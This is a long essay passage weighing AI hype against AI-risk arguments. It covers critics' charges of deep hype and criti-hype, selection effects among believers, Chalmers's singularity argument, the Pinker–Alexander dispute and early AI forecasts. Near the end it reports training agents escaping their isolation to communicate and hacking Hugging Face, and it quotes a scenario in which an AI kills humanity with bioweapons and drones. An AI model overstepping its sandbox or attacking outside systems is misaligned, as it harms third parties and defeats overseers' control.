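Garvey has better evidence that talk about AI brought in funding in the 1980s than in the 1950s. Feigenbaum said that his book had a "huge influence" on the American programme, though he had reason to take the credit. For the 1950s, Garvey relies more on the order of events. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957, the American military might well have funded research on thinking machines even without predictions about chess.

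His history is also stronger evidence against the timetables than against the goals. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, thirty years later than Simon and Newell had predicted. Their date would have badly misled a funder who relied on it, but a sceptic who concluded in 1967 that no machine could ever beat the champion would also have been wrong.

### Deep hype

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) argues that promises of AGI avoid the test that hype about an ordinary product faces when the product either arrives or doesn't. It defines deep hype as a long-lasting pattern of overpromising about the transformation of civilisation, set so far in an undefined future that nobody can check the promises now. In the meantime, the promises continue to attract attention and investment.

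Vagueness makes such promises last. A narrowly defined technology such as insulin has a particular job, and if it fails at that job, its backers have little room to promise something else. Backers of AGI can change the promised use, the date or the definition. Belsunces Gonçalves lists uncertainties about what AGI is, what it is for, when it will come, what it is worth and how it will affect matters such as government and the economy. People fill these gaps with what he calls sociotechnical fictions, imagined technologies that readers don't recognise as fiction because scientists and engineers present them in prototypes and technical documents instead of novels.

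Belsunces Gonçalves gives venture capital a central part in this. Venture capitalists buy stakes in young companies with little or no profit, hoping that a few will grow enormously. They can back a promise that will probably fail, as long as success would pay well enough. He adds that some investors claim to be protecting humanity's future, which lets them present a gamble as a moral duty.

This account describes well how belief in AGI could survive without evidence, but it doesn't show that the evidence is missing. Belsunces Gonçalves starts from the premise that AGI is not technically feasible, citing other critics for the controversy over its feasibility. Without that premise, deep hype is hard to tell apart from an honest long-range forecast. A prediction in 1920 that people would walk on the Moon was also a grand promise that nobody could check at the time. Many AI forecasts also come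 with dates. Kurzweil named 2029 decades in advance, so his critics know when to check his prediction. The charge of deep hype fits best when a forecaster keeps moving the date or redefining the goal.

Belsunces Gonçalves also argues that AGI hype serves a shared programme of cyberlibertarians, who want technology free from democratic regulation, and longtermists, who think protecting future generations should be a central moral concern. But the two groups often want opposite things. Many longtermists who fear extinction ask governments to restrain AI companies, and Andreessen, whom Belsunces Gonçalves treats as a leading cyberlibertarian, has attacked them for it.

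### Wording that inflates claims

Public discussion of AI often blurs the distinction between what it does now and what it might do later. *Social Dynamics of Expectations and Expertise*, an article on AI in humanitarian work, applies a point from sociology that this blurring encourages people and organisations to take part in innovation. A single word can also encourage them to take part.

In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), the AI researcher Drew McDermott made fun of his colleagues' habit of naming parts of their programs after the mental abilities they hoped to reproduce. He called these names "wishful mnemonics". A programmer who labels a procedure UNDERSTAND may come to believe that it understands something, and may persuade others too. McDermott suggested labelling it G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone still found it convincing. One of his examples was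 Simon and Newell's General Problem Solver, a puzzle-solving program whose grand name, he thought, had caused a lot of needless excitement.

In 2024 the philosopher Adriana Placani argued that anthropomorphic descriptions of AI, which attribute human traits to it, are a form of hype because they exaggerate what the systems can do. She said they also distort moral judgements, such as how far to trust a system or whom to blame when it goes wrong.

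Such language is hard to pin down because the words usually have a respectable technical meaning as well. Polysemy, where one word has several related senses, is usually harmless. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) calls it strategic when speakers benefit from more than one sense at once. To the public, an "aligned" AI shares human values. In technical work, alignment often means success on a much narrower measure, such as learning which answers people prefer. A company can benefit from the reassuring sense and, when challenged, defend only the narrow one. The paper calls this "glosslighting".

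LaCroix and colleagues find a clear example in the research paper that popularised "chain-of-thought" prompting, a technique in which a language model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. The researchers wrote in the title that the technique "elicits reasoning", but in the text they left open whether the model was actually reasoning. LaCroix and colleagues call wording strategic if its misleading effect is foreseeable and institutions reward it, even when the speaker is sincere. They trace the practice back to 1955, when John McCarthy coined the term "artificial intelligence" partly to attract attention and funding for a summer workshop.

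Examples of double meanings don't show how many investors or officials the words have misled. McDermott's test also gives a less sceptical result now than it did in 1976. If a model's intermediate steps were called G0034, a valid mathematical proof it produced would still be a proof. The objection to wording is strongest against claims about what goes on inside a model, such as that it understands or introspects, and much weaker against claims about what the model can do.

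### How an honest community can go wrong

Members of the effective altruism movement try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, and many have concluded that reducing the danger from AI should be a priority. Sceptics within the movement have pointed out that members could reach this conclusion honestly and still have reasons to distrust their agreement with one another.

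One reason is selection. Suppose that 1,000 people hear the case that AI threatens humanity, and 50 find it persuasive. Those 50 may change careers, study the subject for years and become the recognised experts on it, while the other 950 go back to what they were doing. A later survey of the experts would find near-unanimity, even though 19 out of 20 people who heard the case were not persuaded. The experts might be right, and they would know more than the rest, but they would agree partly because only people who were already persuaded became experts.

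A similar selection effect applies to arguments. People who think AI may kill everyone have an overwhelming reason to develop the case and answer objections, and donors who agree with them will fund the work. People who think the danger is slight usually have other priorities. The movement's internal critics call this difference a motivation gap, and compare it to the reason missionaries knock on doors and atheists don't. The people who do argue against the idea often dislike its supporters, oppose them politically, or enjoy mocking them. A newcomer therefore finds careful papers on one side and a lot of sneering on the other, and may reasonably but wrongly conclude that no serious objection exists.

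The gap in motivation can't show which side is right. Scientists who believed that industrial chemicals were destroying the ozone layer were also far more motivated than people who didn't take the idea seriously, and the scientists were correct. A possible remedy is to choose capable people regardless of their opinions and pay them to study the question.

Deference can make a few judgements look like many. Suppose that one independent expert's belief in a claim should double your odds that it is true. If you began at 100 to 1 against, ten independent experts would take you to about 10 to 1 in favour, because ten doublings multiply the odds by 1,024. If nine of the ten had simply trusted the first, you should move only to 50 to 1 against. The two groups look the same from outside, and nobody in either has lied. Real communities fall somewhere in between, since members usually check some of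 an argument and take the rest on trust.

Leaving effective altruism can also be hard, because some members get their job, their friends and perhaps their partner through it. That makes it painful to decide that its leaders are badly mistaken. Members who have doubts may drift away, which makes the average opinion of those who remain more extreme even if no one changes their mind.

Much of this applies to AI companies. People who consider AGI a fantasy seldom apply to work at a company that exists to build it. The most worried people may also refuse to join, or may resign, so selection works against both disbelief and extreme alarm. Outsiders can't easily tell which effect is larger.

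### Warnings of doom as advertising

A writer at Talking Points Memo, an American political news site, found it bizarre that one industry calls its product essential, inevitable and quite possibly fatal to everyone. Several critics think these messages support each other. Ng and Newport have both accused AI companies of profiting from fear, but one can make the same charge against people with nothing to sell.

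In 2021 the historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that relies on hype and adds to it. He complained that many critics accept a company's claims of extraordinary powers and merely present those powers as frightening. For example, a critic who warns that a social network can control its users' minds repeats what the company wants advertisers to believe. Vinsel also borrowed the phrase "wishful worries" from the historian David Brock for problems that would be nice to have and that distract people from their actual problems.

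In *How to Fight Big Tech's Hype and Create the Future We Want*, the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna treat people who promise an AI paradise and people who predict an AI catastrophe as two sides of the same coin. In *Prospect*, Bender objects to how the news media decide who counts as an expert on AI. She says they greet people from the industry with astonished belief, whether they predict paradise or catastrophe, and give critics a small space reserved for sceptics. In the same article, Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, fears that governments which write rules for an imagined future will "lose sight of where the real power lies".

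In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that campaigners who wanted to slow AI down helped inflate expectations of it. He grants that most of them meant well, but says that by announcing that language models would soon change the world, they gave the companies "essentially free publicity" and encouraged the White House to think the technology critical to national survival. He suggests this may be partly why the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, reacted so aggressively when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to let the government use the company's AI for mass surveillance or for drones that operate without human control.

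Marcus assumes that the campaigners greatly oversold the technology, and some of his evidence is out of date. In the summer of 2025 he listed basic failures of language models and said he saw no sign that they could outcompete human scientists in anything but menial work. The Riemann proof is hard to reconcile with that. His point about publicity could hold even if the campaigners turn out to be right, because a warning can speed up a race whether or not it is accurate. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb, and the letter helped to start the American effort to build one. Feigenbaum's warning about Japan had a similar effect, although the danger was largely imaginary.

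The harsher accusation is that companies and their staff spread a fear they don't feel. Jacob Coxon's resignation is evidence against it. Coxon, a researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, left Anthropic in September 2026 and said both companies were "gambling with our lives". He added that AI developers sincerely think it might wipe out humanity before the end of the decade. An employee who wanted to advertise Anthropic would hardly quit and accuse it of recklessness. Coxon is also a useful witness to what his colleagues believe, because he worked at both companies.

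Coxon may be wrong even though he is sincere. His sincerity is also compatible with most of the sociological account, which doesn't assume that anyone is insincere. He had worked at two companies full of people who expect AI to become immensely powerful, and he could have sincerely adopted their expectations. Whatever his motives, his posts set off weeks of alarmed news coverage, and Vinsel could call that coverage criti-hype without doubting anything Coxon said.

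Other people who warn about AI have never depended on AI companies for a living. Stephen Hawking warned about it repeatedly and had no AI product to sell. Yudkowsky and Soares work for a non-profit organisation and want governments to stop anyone from building superhuman AI. Such a ban would ruin the companies that their warnings supposedly advertise. The two do benefit from book sales and donations, and fear may well increase both, but that incentive is different from the one Marcus describes.

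Fear is also most useful to a company with little else to show. OpenAI and Anthropic now have many paying customers, who can judge for themselves whether a program fixes their code or drafts a usable contract. It is hard to see why a law firm would be more eager to buy software after hearing that it might lead to human extinction. Investors may react differently, because a young company's price can depend more on hopes for the next decade than on this year's sales, and they might take great danger as a sign of great power. If so, companies whose leaders talk about extinction should raise money more easily than equally capable companies whose leaders dismiss it. Andreessen, who runs one of the wealthiest venture capital firms, invests heavily in AI even though he dismisses the danger.

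## The reply that arguments must be answered, and that sceptics have motives too

Alan Turing raised the question of sceptics' motives in 1950. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician proposed testing whether a machine could pass for a person in a typed conversation, and he answered nine objections to the idea that machines could think. He called one the "heads in the sand" objection: thinking machines would have dreadful consequences, so people hope and believe that nobody can build one. Turing admitted that few people put it so openly, but he thought the feeling affected most of those who considered the subject. He expected it to be strong in intellectuals, because they value thinking more than other people do and base their belief in human superiority on it. He didn't think the objection needed refuting, and wrote that consolation would be more appropriate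 and that people should perhaps seek it in the transmigration of souls.

Cegłowski's diagnosis is almost the reverse of Turing's. He suspected that clever people believe in superintelligence because they overrate intelligence, while Turing suspected that clever people deny machine thought for the same reason. If overrating intelligence explains belief and disbelief equally well, it is poor evidence against either. Turing spent only a few lines on the diagnosis and most of his reply on the other objections. One of these came from mathematical logic, which shows that any given machine of a certain kind must fail to answer some questions. He replied that nobody had shown that people are free of similar limits. Proponents of advanced AI likewise ask their critics to answer the argument, whatever they think of the people making it.

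### An argument in numbered steps

The philosopher David Chalmers, best known for his work on consciousness, tried to make this easier in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He restated Good's argument for an intelligence explosion as a short list of premises, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was false. In his notation, AI is a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, AI+ is more intelligent than any person, and AI++ is as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument runs:

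1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Each line holds only "absent defeaters", meaning that nothing, such as a war or a worldwide ban, stops intelligent beings from using their ability to build others. Chalmers also allowed a lot of time, using "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades.

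Chalmers gave two main reasons for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate it, and the emulation would be an AI. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too. A critic can deny that a computer could reproduce what the brain does. Objecting that the computer would lack consciousness or real understanding doesn't answer the argument, because it only requires the computer to behave intelligently.

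The second premise depends on whether people can extend the method that produces AI. Chalmers gave sexual reproduction as an example of a method that doesn't extend. It creates human-level intelligence, but doing it better doesn't produce cleverer babies. Training a computer program looks more promising, because its makers can add data and computing power.

The third premise is the most vulnerable. It requires that greater intelligence bring a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent machines. Suppose each generation builds a successor 10% more capable than itself. After 50 generations, the machines will be about 117 times as capable as the first. But if the gain halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, they will never be more than about 21% more capable than the first. Chalmers acknowledged diminishing returns as a serious possibility. He also anticipated the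 complaint that intelligence isn't a single quantity. His argument requires only that there be some ability that machines can use to improve that same ability, and that increases along with other abilities people care about.

A reader can assess these premises without knowing whether Chalmers fears death. The premises contain very little about dates. Chalmers wrote that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him, though he thought it more likely than not by 2100. Someone who considers today's timetables absurd could therefore still accept his whole argument.

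Engineers have since supplied evidence on the second premise. Before OpenAI finished training GPT-4, its researchers predicted how well the model would do at predicting text, its basic task, by extrapolating from trial models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. According to the company's 2023 technical report, the prediction was accurate. Such trends are the part of the proponents' case that depends least on imagination. But they measure errors in predicting text, and the researchers could not use them to predict everything the finished model would be able to do.

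Many believers now claim much more than Chalmers did. Williams summarises their view as three claims: that AI will automate most AI research within a few years, that this will quickly produce systems far better than any human at almost every mental task, and that those systems will transform the world very soon afterwards. The proportionality premise supports the first two at most. The third also depends on how fast people can build factories, run clinical trials and change laws.

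Some critics say they are willing to answer the argument but can't find an agreed version of it. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that the AI safety community has "no standard argument to respond to" and no single text that unifies it. The three work at Mechanize, a company that wants to automate human labour, so they are hardly sceptical about what machines can do. They object to the further claim, absent from Chalmers's four lines, that such machines will destroy humanity. A critic who refutes one version of that claim may be told that the real argument is a different one.

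The public also seldom hears an argument. When Hubinger said that the chance of extinction within a decade was above 10%, most people who heard the figure could not check it and could only decide whether to trust him. Prospect complains that journalists showed little interest in where such claims came from, and holds that the proper reply concerns their framing, not the probabilities. That demand is reasonable for testimony, since listeners who must rely on a witness's judgement need to know the witness's interests and associates. It has much less force against a proof or a set of premises, which readers can examine for themselves.

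The Irish Times' *‘I told you so’ will be too late when it comes to AI* (2026) shows that a writer can doubt the motives behind a proposal and still judge it on its merits. After AI leaders called for a slowdown in September 2026, the article said it was natural to suspect that they might really want relief from a ruinously expensive race, or a cosy cartel with tame regulators. It supported a slowdown anyway, arguing that the risks are unknown, possibly huge and hard to contain, and that governments rightly regulate banks, drug makers and nuclear power.

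### The comforts of disbelief

Proponents also accuse their critics of wishful thinking. In December 2024 Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, published *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*. He divided commentators into a camp that considers AI fake and useless and a camp that considers it real and dangerous, and placed himself in the second. He argued that the first camp concentrates on what the systems can't do now and overlooks how quickly developers are improving them. Believing that AI is fake is comforting because it means nobody has to prepare for it.

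Marcus, whom Newton had used as a leading example, answered that the description didn't fit him. He had spent years warning about the dangers of AI and in 2023 had asked the United States Senate to regulate it, so he was hardly offering people reassurance. He considers current systems unreliable, and dangerous partly for that reason. Benjamin Riley, who writes about AI and human cognition, replied that there are several kinds of sceptic, with different objections. Someone who doubts that language models think as people do, for instance, need not have a view on whether the models will put translators out of work.

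Both replies were fair. Newton had also given ordinary evidence against the claim that the technology is useless, including the hundreds of millions of people who were using ChatGPT, and his remarks about comfort added little to that evidence.

A year later the charge had become "AI denialism". Louis Rosenberg, who runs an AI company, argued in the online magazine Big Think that society had entered denial, the first stage of grief, because people feared losing their "cognitive supremacy" to machines. The lawyer Richard Stevens answered him in Mind Matters' *Heavens! Are You an AI Denialist?* Stevens wrote that denialism means rejecting established facts despite overwhelming proof, while denial in the psychological sense is a way of coping with distress, and that Rosenberg had switched from one meaning to the other. Rosenberg had also named none of the people he was diagnosing. The claim that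 AI progress is slowing is a forecast, and someone can make a wrong forecast without being in denial in either sense.

Stevens is a fellow of a centre that promotes "the enduring truth of human exceptionalism", which is very close to the belief that Turing thought people were protecting. That makes him a good example of a motivated sceptic, but his distinction is still correct.

Sceptics are accused of several motives, and the evidence for them varies. The oldest is threatened status. In *Why Can't We Just Tell it to Behave?*, the journalist Claire Berlinski introduces a debate about AI risk by suggesting that her opponent refuses to grasp her point because he feels so threatened by the idea that a language model might produce art as good as Mozart's. She may know him well enough to judge his motives, but her readers don't, and they can learn more by considering whether his proposed guardrails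 would work.

Professional pride is a more likely motive for scholars. A linguist who has argued for decades that children need inborn rules to learn grammar has something to lose if a program learns it from text alone. But the same linguist has spent those decades studying language and may have noticed failures that other people miss. Outsiders would find it hard to separate the pride from the expertise.

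Dislike of the industry is easier to detect, because it can produce bad arguments. Mounk, in *Andy Masley on Why Data Centers Aren't the Real AI Problem*, describes two reactions he hears to data centres' water use. Some people feel that using a chatbot makes them complicit in harming the environment. Others conclude that AI can't transform anything, because the world will run out of water first. The first is a moral objection, and it would be worth making only if AI were a large and lasting industry. The second is a claim about feasibility, with a conclusion that people who dislike AI would welcome. Masley, a writer who has studied the figures, replies that AI's water use looks ordinary compared with that of other industries, given how many people use it. If he is right, the argument from water fails, whatever people's motives for making it.

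Sceptics can have financial interests too. In *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, Jesse Singal objects to a column in which Newport contrasted the strange ideology of AI doomers with the calmer attitude of people such as Jensen Huang. Huang runs Nvidia, which sells the chips that AI companies depend on, and Singal points out that nobody has more reason to oppose a panic. Singal admits that many people in AI safety are odd, and mentions the polyamory and sex parties in some of their circles in Berkeley. He calls it a silly shortcut to discount their claims for that reason, though he adds that he may be biased because he knows some of them and donates to effective altruism. Newport's complaint in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* is partly about conduct, since he objects to the "eccentric way" a few companies pursue AI.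 Conduct is a better target than private lives, because a company's methods affect whether its products are safe.

The comfort of a stable future is harder to document, but one former sceptic has admitted to something like it. The Dutch historian Rutger Bregman (2026), in *Yes, you should panic about AI*, recalls listening for years to "the reasonable people". He believed analysts who said that AI wouldn't get any better, he laughed when ChatGPT couldn't count the letters in "strawberry", and he thought that young researchers who worried about rogue AI were wasting their talent. He now thinks that the reasonable people were wrong for a decade and that the people who sounded insane were right.

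Bregman argues from track records, so he avoids guessing at motives. But his comparison is lopsided. He compares people who called AI a con with the other side's most successful forecasters, and leaves out that side's failures, such as Yudkowsky's prediction about nanotechnology. A fair comparison would have to score both sides on forecasts chosen in advance.

### Pinker and Alexander

The dispute between Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander contains nearly every kind of argument described so far. Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, was sceptical about AI catastrophe in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. The first replies addressed his claims. *Critique of existential threats chapter in Enlightenment Now*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes Émile Torres's complaint that Pinker had attacked "a small village of straw men" and ignored the most serious versions of the case. Torres later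 became a fierce critic of the movement that takes that case most seriously, so loyalty to it probably does not explain the complaint.

In the summer of 2022 Pinker and Alexander debated language models with Marcus, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson and others. The critics were more impressed by the blunders of GPT-3, then the leading model, while Alexander and Aaronson were more impressed by its abilities. Pinker held that intelligence consists of particular mechanisms for solving particular problems, so it made little sense to imagine a general quantity that would grow without limit. New Savanna's *Steven Pinker and Scott Aaronson debate the nature of intelligence and superintelligence* (2022) connects this view to Pinker's research on regular and irregular verbs, which deals with the details of mental computation. This explains a sceptic's opinion by his career, but it does so sympathetically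 and helps the reader understand the opinion.

Pinker was harsher the next year in emails to the writer Richard Hanania, which Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* quotes. He said the reasoning stacked one dubious assumption on another until the result was no longer plausible. This criticism is strong if every step is necessary, since six steps that are each 80% likely have only a 26% chance of all being true. It is weaker if disaster could come by several routes, because ruling out one would leave the others. He also criticised the people, calling the habit an occupational hazard of a community that distinguishes itself by "raw brainpower". That is close to Cegłowski's diagnosis, and it doesn't show that any of the assumptions is false.

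On 20 September 2026, Alexander wrote on X that Pinker had done enough "calling us paranoid and preposterous", and challenged him to a public debate. In another post he accused Pinker of saying, or promoting others who said, that people who fear AI do so only because they are male, or that their unconventional lifestyles make them untrustworthy. These posts were about Pinker's conduct and contained no argument about AI.

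Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, declined six days later. He called formal debates a spectator sport that rewards clever put-downs, apologised for any offence he had given, and praised Alexander's integrity. He denied ever having called Alexander paranoid. He still considered most doomer scenarios preposterous, but said that attacking an idea is not the same as attacking a person. The principle is right, and Alexander could hardly object to the word "preposterous" alone, but it doesn't cover the remark about raw brainpower, which was about people.

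Pinker also made some concessions in the letter, according to *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家 that relays a report by The Decoder. He acknowledged that he had underestimated how capable large language models would become and had not foreseen how recklessly companies would release their products. The second admission may matter more for his position, because he relies on careful engineering to keep AI safe, and that requires companies to be careful.

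Alexander replied with an open letter of his own, which began by directly addressing Pinker's view of intelligence. He argued that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the everyday sense, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point the series will pass human beings. He supported this with evidence that abilities go together. Psychologists find that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and researchers have found similar patterns in rats, primates and birds. He reported that in AI models, a single factor explains about 80% of the variation in scores on tests from grammar to software engineering.

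Alexander also used a parody, a 2017 paper in which Garfinkel and others argued that no machine could ever be larger than a human. In the parody, "large" has no single meaning because a snake is long but only a few inches tall, so it is naive to call any machine larger than a person. Alexander's point was that a vague word can still apply clearly in extreme cases, such as when a cruise ship is called larger than a person.

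This is a good answer to the claim that machines can't surpass people in general because intelligence has many parts. If a machine keeps improving at everything, it will eventually pass people even at the tasks it finds hardest. Whether it will keep improving is a separate question. Alexander accepts that progress must level off eventually, but says nobody has a compelling reason to expect that just below the human level. Pinker also argued that any intelligent system can know the world only through observation and experiment, and the correlation between test scores is no answer to that. A brilliant machine would still have to wait for the results of a drug trial, which would limit how fast it could change medicine, though not how intelligent it could become.

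Alexander then said that Pinker had thought further progress implausible at each stage since 2019. In 2022 Marcus noticed that GPT-2 and GPT-3 couldn't say how many trophies were on a table after someone put down two and added one. Alexander predicted that larger models would overcome such failures, and he says Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. GPT-4 could do the sum, and by 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. In 2023 Pinker observed that models couldn't work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon, and wrote, "I doubt it will improve exponentially".

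The trophy prediction is the better evidence, because the two men expected different results and one of them was right. The 2023 remark is weaker, because someone who doubts exponential improvement can still expect a lot of improvement, and whether progress since then has been exponential depends on what one measures. Together with Pinker's own admission, the record is still a reason to give less weight to his doubts about the next few models. It has less bearing on whether such models would want to harm anyone.

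Pinker's scepticism is most distinctive on that last question. He argues that people who fear superintelligence confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate. He thinks the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that destroys humanity to make more paperclips, combines great intelligence with an idiotic fixation on one goal. The usual reply, which Bostrom made well known, is that a capable machine might seek power without desiring it for its own sake, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without interference.

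An incident in July 2026 gives this reply some support. According to Singal, OpenAI agents that should have been isolated from one another in training found ways to communicate and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were pursuing their task and needed no lust for power to do this. But the incident also fits Pinker's view that the remedy is better engineering. He counts poorly constrained agents among the real dangers, along with bioterrorism and cyberattacks.

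Alexander's letter became personal again when he called Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable". He said it would satisfy him to read Pinker's words back to him on a stage and ask "Really? Really?" after each sentence. Pinker (2026) used the phrase as the first heading of *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, a long essay of 23 November. He followed it with a passage from "AI 2027", a scenario Alexander co-wrote, in which an AI releases biological weapons in mid-2030 and uses drones to kill the survivors.

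Quoting the passage invites the reader to find it absurd. Such a detailed story is very unlikely to come true as written, but so is any detailed story about how a particular bank will be robbed, and banks still need locks. Pinker also pointed out that 2027, which the authors had named as their single most likely year when they published the scenario in April 2025, was now about six weeks away. This argument about track record came too early. The authors' median dates were later, as Pinker noted, and the killing he quoted doesn't happen until 2030, so an uneventful start to 2027 would refute very little.

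Pinker's essay also attacked Alexander's estimates, which put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity between one in five and one in three. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire that awards points to both men, reports that Pinker dismissed such figures as "moods with decimal points". Robbins also observes that the two agree on a great deal, since both think AI is dangerous and want governments to regulate it. Alexander favours international agreements to slow its development, while Pinker prefers independent oversight, legal liability and human control. How much delay is justified depends largely on the odds of catastrophe. Nobody can calculate those odds the way an insurer calculates the risk of fire, so Alexander's numbers do rest on judgement, but so does the word "preposterous", which implies a probability close to zero and needs just as much support.

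## What the forecasts of 1956 to 1990 got wrong

People who doubt today's forecasts often point to the old ones. In the 1950s and 1960s, some of the most distinguished people in computing predicted intelligent machines within a decade or two. They were badly wrong about when such machines would arrive and which methods would produce them. The best-known sceptic of the time was more accurate about the timing but less accurate about what digital computers could ever do.

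### The forecasts and their outcomes

| Forecaster | Wording | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dartmouth proposal, 1955 | "a significant advance can be made in one or more of these problems" | Summer 1956 | Participants did little joint work |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | "a digital computer will be the world's chess champion" | 1967 | 1997 |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | A computer will "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem" | 1967 | Arguably 1996 |
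| Simon and Newell, 1957 | A computer will write music "accepted by critics as possessing considerable aesthetic value" | 1967 | Missed, with no agreed date since |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | "most theories in psychology will take the form of computer programs", or of statements about programs | 1967 | Never happened |
| Rosenblatt, 1958 | "it would be possible to build brains that could reproduce themselves" | No date | Nobody has built one |
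| Simon, 1960 | Within 20 years machines will be able to do "any work that a man can do" | 1980 | Missed |
| Minsky, 1967 | "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved" | "Within a generation" | Missed |
| Minsky, according to *Life*, 1970 | "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" | 1973 to 1978 | Missed, and Minsky denied saying it |

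The first forecast was more modest than its reputation. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) asked for money for ten people to spend two months on problems such as getting machines to use language and improve themselves. They promised an advance, not solutions, and only if a well-chosen group worked together for a summer. But McCarthy recalled in *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987) that the Rockefeller Foundation gave half of the $15,000 they had requested, that most guests came only for short periods, and that there was "no real joint work".

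*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) nevertheless calls the proposal "wildly inaccurate", because the tasks it listed turned out to be much harder than its authors supposed. That description is harsh on the proposal's wording but fair to the confidence behind it. The paper adds that an impartial observer in 1955 should have believed the proposal, because its authors had built computers and learning machines and had divided the problem into sensible parts, and nobody had solid grounds for calling the tasks infeasible.

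*Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), which Simon presented as an after-dinner address in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957, made four predictions for the next ten years, and none came true in that time. Whether a computer has since proved an important new theorem, as one of them predicted, depends on what one counts. In 1976 two mathematicians used a computer to check the many cases in their proof that four colours are enough for any map, but they had devised the argument themselves. In 1996 a program found its own proof of the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that a mathematician and the AI model Claude produced in November 2026 leaves no doubt that machines can contribute to important mathematics. The prediction about psychology concerned how psychologists would choose to write their theories, so faster computers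 could not make it come true later.

In the same address, Simon also claimed that there were "now in the world machines that think, that learn, and that create". This claim about the present was the least defensible part of the talk, because people could check it without waiting ten years. According to extracts on the blog Conversable Economist, Simon warned that successful examples were "still very few". He mentioned a program that could tell the letter A from the letter O, one that proved theorems in logic, and some music by a computer in Illinois that a competent judge had found interesting.

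The chess prediction was also wrong about what a victory would mean. The first AI researchers believed that anyone who got to the essence of great chess would have reached the core of human intellectual behaviour, according to a history by Feigenbaum and McCorduck. Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed the early forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a charitable funder, quotes this history. IBM's Deep Blue won in 1997 by quickly searching enormous numbers of positions, and it could only play chess.

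Some of the boldest claims about the perceptron came from its sponsor and the press. Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell University, had simulated this network of artificial neurons, which learned to sort simple patterns. In July 1958 the New York Times reported that the US Navy, which funded the work, expected it to lead to a machine that could walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. Rosenblatt was almost as bold. Popular Science's *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond* quotes him as saying that artificial brains could come off an assembly line and would be conscious. According to Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning*, the actual machine was a room-sized grid of 400 light sensors.

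In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) proved that simple networks like Rosenblatt's perceptron could not learn certain distinctions, and funding for them nearly vanished. Yet much larger networks descended from the perceptron now recognize images and generate speech and text. The Navy's forecast was absurd as a description of the perceptron, but the Navy was backing a better method than most AI researchers did over the next thirty years.

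Muehlhauser traces Simon's sentence about "any work that a man can do" to 1960, though writers often date it to 1965, when Simon reprinted it in a book. Muehlhauser also thinks people exaggerate it. In the same passage, Simon expected humans to keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving people face to face, so he may not have meant machines with fully human abilities.

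This defence is weak, because Simon could consistently believe that machines would be capable of every job and that people would still hold some. Comparative advantage can leave people with work even if machines are better at everything, because the machines do the jobs where their advantage is greatest. According to *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* in Communications of the ACM, Simon also said in 1960 that within "much less than 25 years" machines would be technically able to replace "any and all human functions in organizations". The usual reading of his forecast is therefore correct. However, his guess that jobs in rough and changeable surroundings would be the hardest to automate has held up far better than his date.

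The *Life* quotation is much less reliable. The journalist Brad Darrach reported that Minsky expected a machine of average human intelligence in three to eight years, and expected it to reach genius level a few months after it began to educate itself. Minsky denied this at once and later said Darrach had made it up. A colleague said that many of the direct quotations in the article were imaginary or out of context. Darrach also misspelled the name of Shakey, the robot he was writing about, and called Alan Turing "Ronald". But Muehlhauser could find no source before 1981 for the cautious view that Minsky later said he had held in 1970. Critics can instead cite Minsky's 1967 forecast, which is undisputed.

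I. J. Good gave several dates for the intelligence explosion. In 1962 he guessed that it would come in 1978 and cost around $500 million. By 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine in 1994, give or take ten years, which was sixteen years later than his 1962 guess.

### Dreyfus, Papert and a game of chess

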